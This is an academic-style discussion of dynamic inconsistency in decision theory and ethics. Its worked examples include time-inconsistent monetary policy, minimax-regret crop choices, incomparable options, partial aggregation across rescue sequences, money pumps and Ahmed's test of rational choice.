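The argument that a person with these attitudes must break a plan assumes that she looks only at what lies ahead. *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker, 1998) calls this consequentialism and defines it as choosing at each node independently of the risks forgone in the past. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) denies that people who violate expected utility have to choose this way, since the risks they have already borne may still count. On this view, the 89% risk of getting nothing remains part of the gamble she is evaluating even though she came through it, so she still compares 22.8 with 20 and gambles as planned.

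On Machina's view, two people with the same tastes and the same two options may rightly choose differently because one of them could have left empty-handed and the other could not. Similarly, someone who had fish for lunch may want something else for dinner, even though lunch is over and her dinner options are the same whatever she ate. But a meal leaves her with a full stomach or a memory of the taste, and it is harder to say what an unlucky draw that never happened leaves behind. The main dispute is over whether such a draw can justify a different choice.

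Etchart-Vincent discusses a theorem, going back to Hammond, about people with complete, transitive and continuous preferences over gambles. If they are consequentialists and multiply probabilities through the tree, they are dynamically consistent if and only if they satisfy the independence axiom. Under that axiom, which people violate in Allais's puzzle, mixing two options with the same chance of some third prize doesn't change their order. Someone who violates it can still be consistent by giving up consequentialism, as Machina proposes, or by refusing to treat an 11% chance of a 10/11 chance as a plain 10% chance. Etchart-Vincent notes that people often fail to multiply in this way, although decision trees are awkward to calculate with without multiplication.

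The theorem covers decision trees in general. Sarin and Wakker show that in a particular tree even minmax, the worst-case rule, can satisfy both consistency and consequentialism, provided the initial set of views about the probabilities contains every combination of the probabilities considered possible at each chance point. The worst case for the whole plan is then the worst first step followed by the worst second step, so working backwards through the tree gives the same answer as judging the plan all at once. Rules that distort probabilities, like the one in the example, are more restricted. In Sarin and Wakker's results, the main family of these rules can depart from expected utility at no more than one stage.

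### After other people have acted

A government's policy can become worth abandoning even if its aims stay the same. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed why in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) stresses that people acting today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow is enough to cause the problem, even without a conflict between the government and its citizens or an unforeseen shock.

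Their best-known example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. To put made-up numbers on this, let normal unemployment be 5%, and let each point of unexpected inflation lower it by one point. The government wants to minimise

cost = inflation² + 6 × unemployment.

The government announces zero inflation. If people believe the announcement and the government keeps its word, unemployment is 5% and the loss is 30. But once wages have been fixed on that basis, 3% inflation would lower unemployment to 2% and reduce the loss to 9 + 12 = 21.

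People who understand this will expect 3% inflation from the start. The government then does best to deliver it, because zero inflation would now push unemployment up to 8% and cost 48. With 3% inflation, unemployment stays at 5% and the cost is 9 + 30 = 39. Everyone would have been better off if the government had been unable to reconsider.

Kydland and Prescott's general argument takes two periods. Let S be social welfare, π₂ the policy in period 2, and x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period. X₁ and X₂ give those decisions as functions of policy, and X₂ also depends on x₁. A government that chooses π₂ when period 2 arrives takes x₁ as given and sets

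∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that chooses π₂ at the outset must also count its effect on what people do beforehand. It adds the following term to the left-hand side before setting the total to zero:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The two governments choose the same policy only if this term is zero, which happens when expectations of policy don't affect what people do in period 1 or when what they do then doesn't affect welfare. Kydland and Prescott say the later government is hard to fault. By the time it acts, it can no longer influence the earlier decisions, so it isn't being short-sighted.

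The same structure appears when a firm tries to keep a rival out of its market. Alone, the firm earns 10. If a rival enters, the firm can share the market and earn 4, or start a price war and lose 1. It threatens a price war, since a rival that believed the threat would stay away. But if the rival enters anyway, it is too late for a price war to keep it out, and the firm does better by 5 if it shares the market than if it fights.

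Such cases are harder to classify than the diner's. On the pavement, each of her plans led to one outcome. The firm's plan leads to different outcomes depending on what the rival does, and the firm never changes how it ranks them. If we compare outcomes, the firm loses its best one when the rival enters, and sharing the market is a second-best choice. If we compare instructions for what to do after entry, the firm has dropped "price war" and accepted "share", which makes the case both fallible and fallacious. Comparing instructions is more useful, because the firm has plainly gone back on its plan.

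It also matters whether the announcement was a promise or a threat. Kydland and Prescott give an example of each. A government promises patents to encourage research, but once an invention exists, letting everyone use it freely would be more efficient. If inventors believe the promise, the government will therefore have a reason to break it. A government may also threaten not to build flood defences for houses on a flood plain, so that nobody will build there. If people believe the threat, the government never has to refuse. It has good reason to build the defences only if people doubted the threat and settled there anyway. A kept promise is therefore better evidence of consistency than a threat that nobody has tested.

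### When choosing an option counts against it

Choosing an option can make it worse by the chooser's own standard. *Stable and unstable choices* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2019) proposes that it is irrational to accept a decision method or moral theory under which choosing a best option sometimes makes it no longer best. The article argues that certain theories of fair distribution fail this test because they give weight to the status quo.

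This can happen when a government ranks reforms by the average percentage change in people's incomes. Suppose Ann earns 10 and Ben earns 5. Reform A would give them 10 and 20, an average rise of 150%. Reform B would give them 20 and 10, an average rise of 100%. The government adopts A. Moving from A to B would then raise Ann's income by 100% and cut Ben's by 50%, an average rise of 25%. The government switches to B, but moving back to A would then also give an average rise of 25%, and each change of plan is both fallible and fallacious.

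In Hammond's drug example, trying the drug changes the person's tastes. Here the government applies the same formula throughout, and only the starting point changes. It could have worked out on the first day that it would never be satisfied with either reform.

Some rules that depend on the status quo avoid this defect. Suppose the government adds up gains in income and subtracts twice the losses. From the original position, A and B both score 15, so either is acceptable. If the government adopts A, moving to B would then give Ann 10 more and Ben 10 less, and Ben's loss counts as 20. B was acceptable at the start but is now worse than staying with A, so the inconsistency is fallible only. It seems harmless, since it only gives the government a reason to stick with its choice, and it doesn't violate the article's condition in this example.

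### What experiments can detect

Dynamic inconsistency is hard to test because behaviour alone doesn't reveal a person's plan. Etchart-Vincent wrote in 2002 that experiments on dynamic choice were still scarce and their results hard to interpret.

In *Consequential inconsistency in dynamic decision making*, Sztajnkrycer and Hotaling (2024) tested whether past luck affects later gambling. Participants chose between a sure reward and a gamble with the same expected value. Those who gambled then made a second choice of the same kind. They gambled more readily after a good outcome than after a bad one, although the earlier outcome did not affect what they could win next. The conference abstract describes such inconsistency as widespread but gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, so it supports little beyond the direction of the result.

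Even a large effect would count against consequentialism rather than dynamic consistency. A participant may have intended all along to gamble again after a win and stop after a loss, in which case she kept to her plan. The options also have equal expected values, so someone who cares only about average winnings finds both acceptable every time, and none of her choices can make her inconsistent.

Sztajnkrycer and Hotaling consider two explanations. The first is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that past luck changes the odds of an independent event. Its usual form fits the result poorly, because someone who thinks a loss is due after a win should become more cautious. The second is that people judge gains and losses from a reference point, which moves after the first outcome. This explanation is closer to the case of the government whose ranking of reforms changed with the status quo.

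Evidence on present bias often compares choices for now with choices for later. In an experiment published in 1999, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman offered people free film rentals. For immediate viewing, most participants picked a lowbrow film. Among films picked at least four days ahead, over 70% were highbrow. Present bias would lead to this pattern if highbrow films are worthwhile but take effort to watch. But temptation could produce the same pattern without any change of preference, and this kind of comparison doesn't by itself show that anyone abandoned a film they had already picked.

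Ericson and Laibson consider preference reversals a well-documented pattern in choices over time, but list their cause as an open question. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from choices about money, because present bias concerns when people enjoy things, not when they get paid. As the philosopher Frank Ramsey observed in 1928, someone who can borrow and lend at the market rate should value delayed money at that rate, however impatient she is to enjoy what it buys.

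The gambling and film experiments could not separate fallible from fallacious inconsistency because participants picked only one option at a time. If a person's pick changes while the old one is still available, she may have rejected an option she once found acceptable, accepted one she once rejected, or done both. She may also have found both options acceptable throughout. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking people at each stage to mark every option they would be content with, and by giving them a reason to answer carefully, for instance by awarding them one of the marked options at random.

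## How can a rejected option become acceptable once others are gone?

People often reject an option only because a better one is available. Once the better option is gone, they no longer have that reason to reject the first. In a staged choice, the chooser can remove the better option herself by moving to a part of the decision tree that doesn't contain it.

Losing other options can't make a person's choices inconsistent if she has a complete and stable ranking. It can if her ranking has gaps, if she judges options by how much she might regret them, or if she thinks that some harms outweigh any number of smaller ones.

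### A gap in the ranking

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kay can't rank a six-day beach holiday with her children (A) against a two-month course in oil painting (B). If she thought them equally good, adding a seventh day at the beach (A+) would make her prefer the holiday. It doesn't, so she isn't indifferent between A and B. She prefers A+ to A but can't rank either against B.

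Suppose the travel agent will hold A+, the seven-day holiday, only until Friday, but will hold A and B until the end of the month. On Friday Kay lets A+ go to keep B open. That seems reasonable, since neither A+ nor A is better than B. At the end of the month she can have A or B, and B is not better than A. She may therefore take A, in which case she has given up a day at the beach for nothing.

Like the job-seeker's, Kay's inconsistency is purely fallacious, because B is acceptable throughout.

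The gap between A and B is essential. Take any chooser with fixed, transitive preferences who accepts any option that no other option on the menu beats. Suppose she rejects y at the first stage but accepts it at the second, while x, a first-stage optimum, is still available.

1. x doesn't beat y, or she would still reject y.
2. y doesn't beat x, or x wouldn't have been optimal.
3. She isn't indifferent between x and y. If she were, whatever beat y at the first stage would have beaten x as well.

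So x and y must be unranked. The slightly better holiday shows that Kay's ranking is incomplete, and losing that same option makes her inconsistent.

Kay loses only one day in one such sequence, but she can repeat it. If the agent cuts another day each month, she can keep the course open each time while the holiday shrinks from six days to five and then to four. This stops when the holiday is so short that she would clearly rather paint. She can therefore lose at most the whole range of holidays that she can't rank against the course.

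Kay loses A+ because a deadline passes. In an example by the philosopher John Broome, which the Encyclopedia retells, carrying out one plan removes the better version of the alternative. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him there. Broome assumes that submitting to God and saving Isaac are too different to weigh against each other. Abraham can refuse to set out (A+), go and sacrifice Isaac (B), or set out and turn back at the foot of the mountain (A). Turning back is worse than refusing at once, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son. But Abraham has to set out to keep B open, and once he does, he can no longer choose A+, and none of his remaining options is better than turning back.

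Philosophers disagree about whether any two options are really impossible to rank, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the answer. As the Encyclopedia points out, people often treat very different options as unranked because comparing them would be too taxing, and someone who does that will choose as Kay does.

### Regret

A chooser who compares options by regret can be inconsistent even though her method always selects an option. Suppose a farmer doesn't know whether the summer will be dry or wet and won't assign probabilities to either. She uses minimax regret, a rule that goes back to Leonard Savage. For each crop and each kind of summer, she works out how far that crop would fall short of the best one available. She then picks the crop whose worst shortfall is smallest.

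| Crop | Dry summer | Wet summer | Worst regret with rice available | Worst regret without rice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorghum (x) | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Barley (y) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Rice (z) | −2 | 10 | 8 | not available |

Sorghum would earn a farmer 8 less than rice in a wet summer, and rice would earn her 8 less than sorghum in a dry one. Barley would never earn more than 6 less than the best crop, so she plans to grow barley. She has to rent a field in winter and sow in spring. The low field suits only rice and the high field suits only sorghum and barley, so she rents the high field.

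By spring, rice is no longer an option. In a wet summer, barley would now earn the most, at 4, and sorghum would earn only 2 less. In a dry summer, barley would earn 3 less than sorghum. So she sows sorghum, although she has learned nothing about the weather since winter and neither crop's earnings in a wet or dry summer have changed. Sorghum looked bad in winter because rice might have earned 10, even though she never meant to grow rice.

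The farmer's case is both fallacious and fallible, because she takes up sorghum and drops barley. Regret can produce a purely fallacious case only through a tie. If barley earned 5 in a wet summer, its worst regret would be 5 with rice available, and she would still plan on barley. Without rice, barley and sorghum would each have a worst regret of 3, so she would accept either.

The rule is meant to be sensitive to the menu, and Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, explains why someone might want that. Suppose a person can take any share of a bet that wins 9 or loses 1. If she looks only at the worst outcome, she takes none of it, and she would do the same if it won 9,000. If she maximises expected winnings, she takes all of it or none in almost every case, and either can turn out badly wrong. Under minimax regret, she takes 90%. She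 then wins 8.1 or loses 0.9, and either way ends up 0.9 short of the best she could have done. If she could take twice as much of the bet, she would double her stake, because she could miss out on twice as much. The rule measures how wrong a choice turns out to be, which depends on what else she could have done.

### News and lost opportunities

Hayashi separates two sources of dynamic inconsistency, new information and changes in the available opportunities. The farmer's inconsistency comes entirely from lost opportunities. Hayashi also gives an example that involves both sources.

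An investor holds a share that she can sell now, sell after one price change, or keep until after a second. Selling now counts as 0. The price will first rise by 5 or fall by 7. After a rise, it will go up by another 14 or down by 4. After a fall, it will go up by 11 or down by 9. Under minimax regret, her best plan is to hold now, keep holding if the price rises, and sell if it falls. With that plan, she is never more than 11 short of the best she could have done. If she also planned to hold after a fall, she might end up with −16, when selling at the start would have given her 0.

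After the price falls, selling gives −7, while holding gives 4 or −16. Selling could leave her 11 worse off than holding, but holding could leave her at most 9 worse off than selling. So she holds, contrary to her plan.

She switches because selling at the start has dropped out of the comparison, not because of the bad news. If she still compared her options with the 0 she could have had at the start, holding would risk a regret of 16 and selling now a regret of 11, so she would still prefer to sell.

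Hayashi turns the distinction into a test, consistency to information arrival, which compares what a person would choose before and after some news while her opportunities otherwise stay the same. Suppose she assigns probabilities to events and raises each possible regret to some power before averaging. She passes if she updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, and uses the same power at every stage. Even if she passes, she may reverse her choice when her options shrink.

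Full dynamic consistency is more demanding. Hayashi proves that it requires condition alpha at every stage after the first. Within this family of regret-based rules, only expected utility maximisation meets that requirement, apart from some leeway at the first stage.

Kay, however, meets Hayashi's full condition. It requires that, for anything a person would choose from the full menu at the start, some first move leads to a point where she would still choose it. For Kay, booking the holiday leads to A+, and letting it go leads to a point where B is acceptable. The condition also requires that her later self would choose nothing from the full menu that her earlier self would reject, which holds because Kay's judgement of the full menu never changes. The condition allows her to come to accept A from the smaller menu as well. So Hayashi's dynamic consistency is weaker than the equation C(N)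 = C(M) ∩ N. It rules out the farmer's choices, which violate alpha, but allows a purely fallacious case like Kay's.

The farmer's comparison changes again if she foresees her later choices. In Hayashi's account, a sophisticated chooser takes her later behaviour as given and measures regret only against outcomes she can bring about. The farmer would know that renting the high field means growing sorghum, so she would compare sorghum only with rice and leave out barley, her original choice. Sorghum and rice each have a worst regret of 8, so she would accept either field.

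### Searching a shrinking menu

Regret can also discourage someone from starting to look. In *Pandora's Box Reopened*, Auster and Che (2026) study a person who faces several closed boxes, each holding a prize or nothing. She pays for each box she opens and can stop at any time. She has no idea how likely the prizes are, so she minimises her worst possible regret, measured against someone who can see inside the boxes and opens the cheapest one with a prize.

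The searcher's worst case never has more than one prize. If there are several and all are removed except the one in the cheapest box, the person who can see inside does as well as before, but the searcher may take longer or find nothing. An extra box therefore matters to her mainly as one more place where a single prize might be hidden.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and a box costs 2 to open. With one box, she opens it with probability 80%. This balances her two possible regrets, since an 80% chance of wasting 2 and a 20% chance of missing a net gain of 8 both come to 1.6. For n boxes with nearly equal costs c and a prize worth u, Auster and Che show that the probability of starting to search approaches

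(u − c) / (u + (n − 1)c/2),

as long as u is greater than (n + 1)c/2. With u = 10 and c = 2, it is about 57% for five boxes and 47% for eight. With ten boxes the proviso fails, and the probability approaches zero. She could have searched just five of the ten, but the prize might have been in the other five. Remove those, and searching the five that remain becomes an acceptable choice again.

This fits some field evidence. Auster and Che cite an experiment in which shoppers were less likely to buy jam when offered 24 varieties than when offered 6, though they add that such effects are not universal. The experiment found a difference between displays, which doesn't show that any one shopper reversed a decision.

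Within a single search, the person may also plan from the start to act in a way that looks like changing her mind. If the gaps between costs narrow as the boxes get more expensive, she considers giving up after each of the cheap boxes, but once she reaches the expensive ones, she searches until she finds a prize or runs out of boxes. Auster and Che first assume that she can commit to her plan, which they acknowledge makes a difference under minimax regret. They also report that, when all boxes cost the same, their results hold even if she can reconsider along the way. So a rule that depends on the menu need not produce inconsistency in every tree. It may matter that an empty box sets no standard for what she could have had, whereas the farmer's rice would still have earned 10 in a wet summer.

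### Harms that count only in some company

Many people would save a million strangers from paralysis rather than one from death, but would save one from death rather than any number from headaches. Philosophers call this partial aggregation, the view that many lesser harms can together outweigh a graver one only if they are close enough to it in seriousness. The examples below use three verdicts from Joe Horton's 2018 paper *Always Aggregate*: we should save 20 arms rather than one life, 20 fingers rather than one arm, and one life rather than any number of fingers.

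A rescuer can reach only one of three places. At the first, one person will die without help. At the second, 20 people will each lose an arm, and at the third, 400 people will each lose a finger. The verdicts compare only two options at a time, but one natural way to extend them to all three is to save the arms, because the arms outweigh the life and the fingers don't count while a life is at stake.

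The rescuer takes a road that leads to the second and third places but not the first. Now nobody within reach is about to die, so the fingers count again, and 400 of them outweigh 20 arms. She leaves the 20 people she set out to save and goes to a group she had rejected. The dying person plays the same part as the rice. She was never going to save that person, but the fingers didn't count while she could.

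Extending the verdicts differently wouldn't help. In pairs, the arms beat the life, the fingers beat the arms, and the life beats the fingers. If she would accept only one of the three groups, we can remove the group it beats and leave the one that beats it. If she would accept two or more, we can keep two of those and remove the third group, and she must then reject one of the two. Either way, she rejects an optimum that is still available.

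### Horton's corridor and Wu's islands

In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (2013), Dougherty argues that we can't consistently accept a tiny risk of death to cure one headache while refusing to let one person die to cure many headaches, because a death becomes likely if we keep taking the risk. In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020), Horton uses a sequence of choices to argue against partial aggregation altogether. Wu slightly simplifies Horton's argument in *Aggregation and Reductio* (2021).

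Suppose you can cure a stranger's headache by snapping your fingers, with a one-in-a-zillion chance that someone else will die. It seems you should, since people run such risks when they drive to the shop for aspirin. But you shouldn't snap if it would cure a zillion headaches and certainly kill one person. Now suppose you walk down a corridor past a zillion buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives another person a ticket in a lottery with a zillion tickets. At the end, one ticket is drawn and its holder dies. Each press seems like the first snap, so you should press every button. But pressing them all has the same result as the second snap.

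Suppose you decide in advance to press the first thousand buttons and stop. When you reach the next one, you can still stop, but another cure seems worth another tiny risk. If you press, you abandon your plan for an outcome you had rejected, so the case is both fallible and fallacious. If you had decided to press nothing, the first press would have made that plan impossible. Pressing all the buttons would still be worse than pressing none, but you could no longer choose to press none.

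Horton concludes that we should accept full aggregation, the view that enough smaller harms can outweigh any larger one. Wu defends partial aggregation in reply, but first makes the problem harder to escape by removing the risk. In Wu's case, there are six islands, and on each of three days you must choose which of two islands to save. You know all this in advance.

| Day | First island | Second island | Verdict |
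|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A: 2 lives | D: 40 arms | Save D |
| Tuesday | B: 80 arms | E: 1,600 fingers | Save E |
| Wednesday | C: 3,200 fingers | F: 1 life | Save F |

If you follow the verdicts, you save 1 life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. If you had chosen the other island each day, you would have saved twice as many of each. In *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, Hart (2025) defends partial aggregation against the related charge that groups which lose separately can win when combined.

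A full aggregationist can't reach all three verdicts. If each harm had a fixed weight, Monday's verdict would imply that an arm is worth more than a twentieth of a life, and Tuesday's would imply that a finger is worth more than a twentieth of an arm. Then 3,200 fingers would be worth more than eight lives, and Wednesday's verdict would be wrong.

Wu finds three steps in Horton's argument. The first is that a choice within a sequence has the same moral status as a similar choice made on its own. The second is that if each choice is right, so is the whole sequence. The third is that if the sequence is right, it would also be right to choose its outcome directly. Partial aggregation is inconsistent with the three taken together, but Wu argues that many other views are too.

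One of Wu's examples spreads Kay's problem over two purchases. On Monday you choose either coffee plus a dollar or plain tea, and on Tuesday either tea plus a dollar or plain coffee. If you can't rank the drinks even when one comes with a dollar, you may take the plain drink both days, though the other choices would have given you the same two drinks and two dollars. Each choice was permissible, but directly choosing the two drinks without the money would not have been.

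The reply has a weak point, because you are merely allowed to take the plain tea, whereas partial aggregation requires you to save D. Horton's argument also works if it starts from what is required at each step and concludes only that the whole sequence is permissible. Against this version, Wu has to rely on circular preferences, such as those of someone who would accept a barely perceptible increase in electric shocks for $10,000 each time but would refuse a thousand such increases together. Wu concedes that such preferences are far more controversial than partial aggregation, but asks why anyone should keep this version of the three steps and reject the others.

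Wu's deeper objection is that the three steps mix two ways of thinking. On the Immediate Perspective, you consider only what today's choice affects, including any effect on your later options. On the Planning Perspective, you look at every outcome you could reach and choose a sequence that leads to one of the best. You should save D, E and F on the Immediate Perspective, but A, B and C on the Planning Perspective. Wu compares the Immediate Perspective with naive or sophisticated choice and the Planning Perspective with resolute choice. When preferences are transitive and the tree is finite, both perspectives lead to the same choices, so our intuitions about ordinary cases can't show that both apply to the islands.

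Both views have some support. Nothing you do on Monday affects the people on F or your chance of helping them on Wednesday, so it isn't obvious why they should matter to Monday's choice. But if you promised on Monday not to help someone on Sunday, and could break that promise, making it wouldn't affect that person either. Yet their interests seem to be a reason not to make it.

Horton objects to both the Immediate Perspective and the Planning Perspective. Suppose that on Monday you could also save A, B and C all at once, or D, E and F all at once. On the Immediate Perspective, you would then have to save A, B and C. You would be forbidden to save D, E and F in one step, even though you would have to save them in three steps if the one-step options were unavailable. Or suppose your heart is weak and you may not live until Tuesday. On the Planning Perspective, whether you should save A or D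 on Monday would depend on your health.

Wu answers that each objection appeals to the other perspective. Someone must already be planning over outcomes to think it irrelevant how many steps it takes to reach them, and must already be looking at Monday alone to think it irrelevant whether Tuesday comes. I think this is right, but both objections remain, because a partial aggregationist has to choose a perspective and accept the verdict that Horton finds absurd.

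Kay, the farmer and the rescuer each judge an option against the whole menu. An option they rejected at first can become acceptable by the second stage because the alternatives that counted against it are no longer available.

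## Is either kind of inconsistency irrational?

A fallacious inconsistency can harm the chooser by leaving her with something she rejected at the start, but a purely fallible one can't, because then C(N) ⊆ C(M). The same holds over several stages. Suppose she moves from M to N and then to a still smaller menu P, and each move leaves her something she accepted before it. If neither move involves a fallacious inconsistency, then C(P) ⊆ C(N) ⊆ C(M), so whatever she ends up with was acceptable to her at the start.

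This remains true when changing course is expensive, as long as we count the expense as part of the outcome. Suppose the committee that switched from Bergen to Athens had already paid a deposit in Bergen. By switching, it gets Athens minus the deposit. If it would have refused that outcome when it could still have had Athens without losing a deposit, then it is accepting a reject, and the case is no longer purely fallible.

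In a fallacious case, an option she originally judged optimal may also remain acceptable, but her later judgement gives her no reason to choose it over the one she originally rejected.

### Money pumps

Philosophers often try to show that a pattern of preferences is irrational by describing a money pump, a series of trades that a person is willing to make one by one but that together leave her worse off. Suppose Alice prefers a cherry to an apple, a banana to a cherry, and an apple to a banana. She starts with an apple, and a trader charges her one cent for each swap. After three swaps, she has an apple again but is three cents poorer.

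The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a money pump that works even if Alice sees it coming. The trader comes on exactly three mornings, and Alice knows it. Depending on how many times she trades, she can end with her apple at no cost, a cherry for one cent, a banana for two, or an apple for three. On the last morning she will trade whatever she is holding. If she has traded once by the second morning, trading again will therefore leave her with the three-cent apple rather than the two-cent banana, so she trades. If she hasn't traded by then, trading will leave her with the banana rather than the cherry, so she trades in that case too. On the first morning, trading will therefore lead to the three-cent apple and refusing will lead to the two-cent banana. She prefers the apple, so she makes the first of her three trades.

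The money pump depends on fallacious inconsistency. Suppose Alice would accept anything from the full list except the three-cent apple, but would accept any of the other three outcomes once the free apple is gone. Her first trade makes the three-cent apple acceptable while the cherry and the banana are still available, and this inconsistency is purely fallacious. After the second trade, only the banana and the three-cent apple remain, and she now rejects the banana, so her inconsistency is also fallible. A purely fallible chooser can't lose money this way as long as she keeps an acceptable option available.

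The Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed discusses this pump in *Rational choice*, a paper also listed as *What rationality is* (2020), and finds two faults in the usual argument. First, a person needn't mind getting something she would have rejected in a choice between two options, if she would have accepted it from the full menu. Second, Alice's preferences among fruits ruin her only if she also reasons backwards from the last morning, comparing just the two outcomes she expects to reach. She could instead look at the whole list, see that the three-cent apple is the only outcome she wants to avoid, and refuse the first trade. She then can't make three trades, and she accepts every outcome still open to her.

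### A test of the whole pattern

Ahmed proposes a different standard. Let T* be the set of all outcomes in a tree T, and let C*(T) be the outcomes that a person's own choices might lead her to. Her choices are rational if and only if, for every tree,

C*(T) ⊆ C(T*).

So no tree may lead her to an outcome she wouldn't have accepted from the full menu. The choice function here covers her choices between branches as well as between final outcomes.

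The standard is meant to identify people we could argue out of their choices without giving them new information or appealing to values they don't share. If Alice fails it, we can show her a tree in which her own choices alone might lead to an outcome she wants to avoid. If she passes, she can reply that she will end up with something she finds acceptable, whichever tree we show her.

Some tastes lead to inconsistency however carefully a person chooses among the branches of a decision tree. Ahmed illustrates this with five choice functions over three outcomes. The table shows which outcomes each function accepts from each menu, and how its choices from the smaller menus compare with its choices from the full one. Smaller menus without a label are consistent with the full menu.

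| | From {a, b, c} | From {a, b} | From {a, c} | From {b, c} | Can the tastes pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | a, b | a (fallible) | c (both) | b | Yes |
| C₂ | a, c | a, b (fallacious) | a, c | c | Yes |
| C₃ | a, b | a (fallible) | a, c (fallacious) | b | Yes |
| C₄ | a | a | c (both) | b (second best) | No |
| C₅ | a | a, b (fallacious) | a | b (second best) | No |

Two of these match earlier examples. C₁ describes the conference committee's choices, with Athens, Bergen and Cork as a, b and c. C₂ describes the job-seeker's choices, if a is the job in another line of work, b is the lower-paid version of the first job and c is the better-paid version.

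C₂ has a fallacious case at {a, b}, because b becomes acceptable while a is still available, but it can still pass. In any tree over all three outcomes, c is available at the start, and the agent takes only a or c from any menu that includes c. If she keeps c available at every move, she never faces {a, b}.

An agent who chooses by C₅ has no such protection. Suppose the first choice is between {a, b} and {b, c}, and she would accept only a from the full menu. If she takes the first branch, she might choose b, which she had rejected, and if she takes the second, she certainly will.

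An option is an anchor if, as long as it stays on the menu, the chooser accepts nothing that she would have rejected from the full menu. The better-paid job is an anchor for the job-seeker, and Bergen is one for the committee. More generally, tastes can pass Ahmed's test exactly when every menu has at least one anchor. The chooser can then avoid rejected options in any tree by always taking a branch that keeps the anchor available. Without an anchor, every option belongs to some smaller menu from which she might choose something she would have rejected from the full menu. If a tree offers only those smaller menus, she might end up with a rejected option whichever branch she takes.

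Condition beta-plus makes every first-stage optimum an anchor, whereas Ahmed's test requires only one. A stable chooser who is never fallacious therefore has tastes that can pass the test, however often she is fallible. So the asymmetry between the two kinds of inconsistency also holds across all possible trees.

Someone whose tastes can pass still fails if she takes the wrong branch. If the job-seeker lets the better-paid job expire and then takes the lower-paid one, her choices as a whole fail. To be safe, she must take the better-paid job before it expires, unless she can accept the job in the other field immediately. That is a lot to ask of someone who finds the other job just as acceptable and might well have chosen it later.

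The job-seeker is also lucky that only one of her jobs comes in two versions. Suppose instead that each job has a better-paid version, A+ and B+, and that she can't rank either version of one job against either version of the other. From {A+, A, B+, B} she would accept only A+ or B+. But if one branch offers A+ and B and the other offers B+ and A, she might take B on the first or A on the second, both of which she would reject from the full set. No option is an anchor, so her tastes can't pass.

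### What alpha and beta have going for them

Ahmed's test allows some odd behaviour. In one of Ahmed's examples, a diner would take either fruit or ice cream when cheese is also on the menu, but only fruit when the cheese is gone. This seems odd because she was never going to order the cheese. Ahmed agrees that it is odd but denies that it is irrational, because she always gets a dessert she would have accepted from the full menu.

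A defender of alpha can reply that accepting an option means judging nothing else on offer to be better, so removing items from the menu can't be a reason to reject ice cream. On this view, the diner made a mistake about at least one menu, even if it did her no harm. The reply relies on the assumption that rational choice always aims at the best option by some fixed comparison, which Ahmed rejects. It doesn't rely on past options still mattering, since it would apply equally to a diner who saw the two menus in different restaurants and never made a plan.

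*What We Choose, What We Prefer*, a paper in *Synthese*, looks for an account of choice on which conditions like these are plausible but can be violated. The second requirement rules out the kind of redescription that would make every chooser consistent.

Beta faces a more serious counterexample, which Ahmed takes from Horton. Two children are about to be crushed in a collapsing building. You can do nothing, save one child and lose your arms, or save both and lose your arms. Many people think that you may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great, but that if you make it you must save both. If you could save only one child, you would be permitted either to save that child or to do nothing. "Save one" is permissible from the smaller menu but wrong from the larger, although "do nothing" is permissible from both. These verdicts violate beta and have the same structure as C₂. If rationality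 required beta, it would be irrational to be willing to choose all and only the permissible options.

Hammond's standard is stricter than Ahmed's. It requires that the outcomes a person might reach through a tree be exactly those she would accept in a direct choice, so C*(T) = C(T*). Ahmed replies with the example of a search committee that would gladly appoint any of three suitable candidates. The personnel department makes the committee eliminate one candidate first. It always eliminates the last in the alphabet and then picks at random from the other two, so that candidate never gets the job. This may be unfair, but the committee wanted only a suitable person and always gets one. The same defence covers the conference committee when it drops Bergen. If a purely fallible change is wrong, it must be wrong for a reason other than the chooser's own ends, such as what she owes to people who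 relied on the plan.

### Two sets of tastes

So far we have assumed that the chooser's tastes stay the same. If they change, the test still shows that something has gone wrong, but not which set of tastes is at fault.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he cares about that day's pain as much as anyone would. Suppose he expects 5 units of pain on Tuesday and 5 on Wednesday. On Monday he agrees to 3 more units on Tuesday in exchange for 1 fewer on Wednesday, which leaves him facing 8 and 4. On Tuesday morning he accepts 2 more units on Wednesday to avoid 3 that day. He ends up with 5 and 6, which is worse than what he started with.

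Parfit thought the man was irrational because he had no reason to treat Tuesdays differently. Ahmed, who gives a version of this pump with other numbers, replies that it shows a problem only with the combination of Monday's tastes and Tuesday's. Someone who never cared about pain on any Tuesday, even while it was happening, would have refused the second trade, and so could not be exploited this way.

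The diner who plans on fish and orders steak is in a similar position. Outside the restaurant, she can see that her tastes will change and keep her from ordering the fish she now wants. But at the table she can say that she wants the steak. We can call ordering steak irrational only if we also claim that her earlier tastes have authority over her later ones.

### Frieda's fee

The argument about risk also depends on which of a person's preferences set the standard. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (Thoma 2018) gives the example of Frieda. Like many people in Allais's puzzle, she plans to gamble but prefers the certain million once she reaches the choice.

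Hammond's case against Frieda combines two demands. At each point she should choose the prospect she then prefers, and her choices together should match the plan she would have picked at the start. Thoma argues that the two demands rest on different views of Frieda's ends.

- Suppose her ends are given by her preferences among the prospects still open to her. She is then right to take the million, and it is irrelevant that this breaks her plan.
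- Suppose they are given by her preferences among the prospects she had at the start, including the 89% chance of nothing. She should then gamble, as Machina would have her do, and her preference on arrival is irrelevant.

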